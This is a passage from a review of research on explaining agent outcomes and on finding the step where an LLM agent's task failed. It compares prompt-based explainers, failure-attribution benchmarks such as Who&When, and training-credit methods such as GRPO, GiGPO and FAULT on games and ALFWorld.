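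Corcoll and colleagues wrote six versions of the instructions, based on different ideas of what makes an explanation good.

| Version | What it asks the model to look for |
|---|---|
| B | Plausible contributors, or none if the evidence is weak |
| HP | Events whose removal would make the outcome less expected |
| D | An explanation that would fail if its details changed |
| LB | Stable patterns that explain more than this one outcome |
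| LS | As few underlying patterns as possible |
| LI | A combination of breadth, simplicity and specific evidence |

HP is inspired by Halpern and Pearl's work on actual causation, but it is closer to the but-for test because it doesn't require the model to hold any facts of the episode fixed. A model that followed the HP instructions literally would therefore not count Suzy's throw as a cause.

The researchers compared the six versions only on KuaiRand, a dataset of video recommendations, where the outcome to explain was whether a user came back. On one measure, all six gave better average predictions of engagement than equal credit, and LB gained the most, about 2 percentage points. On the four measures of ranking, LaRe, an earlier method that uses a language model to help predict the return, gained more than any of the six. Nobody knows why these users came back, so the comparison can't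 show which version found the true causes.

Crafter and WordCraft are better tests because their rules are known. In Crafter, the agent received its reward only at the end of each episode, and episode limits ranged from 150 to 1,000 steps. PPO performed close to random play. The explanation method and LaRe performed similarly at 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps the explanation method scored about twice as high as LaRe.

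In WordCraft, an agent combines items to create new ones, as in the game Little Alchemy 2. All the methods solved tasks that needed two combinations. On tasks that needed three, only the explanation method came close to a perfect score, while PPO did little better than random play and LaRe barely learned. The language model's explanations trained the agent almost as well as those of an ideal explainer that knew the true recipes.

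These results are encouraging, but the experiments didn't directly test whether the explanations are true. The researchers didn't remove a named event and rerun the episode, or report how often the language model's explanations matched the recipes. The model may also already know the rules of these games. In a test on movie recommendations, the method did worse when the researchers hid the titles, which suggests it relies heavily on prior knowledge. It might be much less reliable for a company's private software, where a developer would most need the help.

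### Finding the step that made an agent fail

Separate research tries to identify directly which agent and which step caused a failure. Who&When (2025) is a benchmark of logs from teams of agents that failed at their tasks, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Finding the agent is easier than finding the step, because an agent may act many times in one log.

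Finding the step where an agent went wrong remains hard for simple methods. In the experiments of *DeFA* (2026), a baseline called Step-by-Step identified the right agent in 41 to 47 percent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 percent, and it came within three steps in about 60 percent. One difficulty is that later steps often look worse than the original mistake because they build on it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this downstream contamination and tries to correct it by passing evidence of an error from later steps back to the steps they depend on.

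The decisive step isn't always well defined either. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves that if a web task is solvable, the environment is deterministic and the number of steps is limited, every failed episode has exactly one first fatal step, after which success is impossible. But that step can be a poor explanation of the failure. If an agent wastes 20 steps in a loop and then runs out of time, the first fatal step may be the twelfth wasted step, which was no worse than the others. The paper therefore also considers a second reading, in which the failure begins when the agent enters the loop.

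Who&When Pro avoids some of these problems by creating failures on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step and kept the cases where the result changed to failure. This produced 12,326 failures with labels based on actual interventions, so each inserted error passes the but-for test by construction. But real failures may have several causes, or involve a mistake that mattered only because of another, and a single inserted error doesn't represent those cases well.

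### Using training credit to find the failure

At least two studies have tested whether signals from training can find the failing step. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with the reference model from which it started:

credit = β log [π_trained(a | s) / π_reference(a | s)]

Here β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference. Oh and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly trained policy, this equals the action's advantage under the penalized objective.

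In the key-and-door game, with a reference that acts at random and β set to 0.2, the trained agent opens door A more than 99 percent of the time when it has the key. The three steps of the earned win get credits of about 0.11, 0 and 0.14. Those of the lucky win get −0.25, 0 and 0, so leaving the key counts as a mistake and the coin flip gets no credit. If the agent takes the key but opens door B, the last step gets −0.86, which is correct because opening door B was the error. Comparing with the reference helps because an ordinary advantage gives a well-trained agent almost no credit for choosing door A.

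On the Who&When benchmark, Oh and colleagues chose the step with the lowest score. This worked better than general reward models, and on the hand-crafted part of the benchmark it rivalled AgenTracer, a method trained for the task. The scores came from models that hadn't produced the logs, so they reflect which actions the scoring model's training had discouraged. Real models are also imperfectly trained, and the researchers chose the best way to combine token scores separately for each application.

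Zhu and colleagues compared the credits from three training methods with the decisive steps in failed ALFWorld episodes. Their own method, FAULT, prompts the model to diagnose its errors and quote the step where each occurred. It uses the results of many episodes to estimate how harmful each type of error is, then divides a penalty among the identified steps. A separate language model, which didn't see the penalties, marked the decisive step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would most likely have saved the episode.

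The table shows how often the most penalized step was within one step of the step the judge chose. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the judge's step always comes first in the method's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second. All three agents started from the same model.

| Method | Top step within one step of the judge's | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
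| Random ranking | 9.9% | 0.266 | – |
| GRPO | 15.3% | 0.306 | 71.6% |
| GiGPO | 11.9% | 0.303 | 80.6% |
| FAULT | 34.1% | 0.494 | 91.0% |

GRPO beats a random ranking only because the training setup adds a small penalty for invalid commands, which sometimes mark the right step. GiGPO's largest penalty typically came five steps too late. GiGPO penalizes a failed attempt at every state that a successful attempt also reached, so many steps before and after the mistake can share the penalty.

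The judge's labels are weaker evidence than those in Who&When Pro, since nobody corrected the marked steps and reran the episodes. When the judge relabelled 48 episodes, its new label was within one step of the original in 75 percent of them. Each method also had its own set of failed episodes, 300 each for FAULT and GiGPO but only 48 for GRPO. FAULT may have had a further advantage because language models produced both its diagnoses and the labels, and the two models could apply similar criteria for what counts as a mistake.

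GiGPO's task completion rate was 9 percentage points higher than GRPO's, but it was no better at finding the decisive step. FAULT did better than GiGPO on both measures in ALFWorld, but on a set of search tasks with at most four steps, it scored 43.8 percent and GiGPO scored 46.5 percent.
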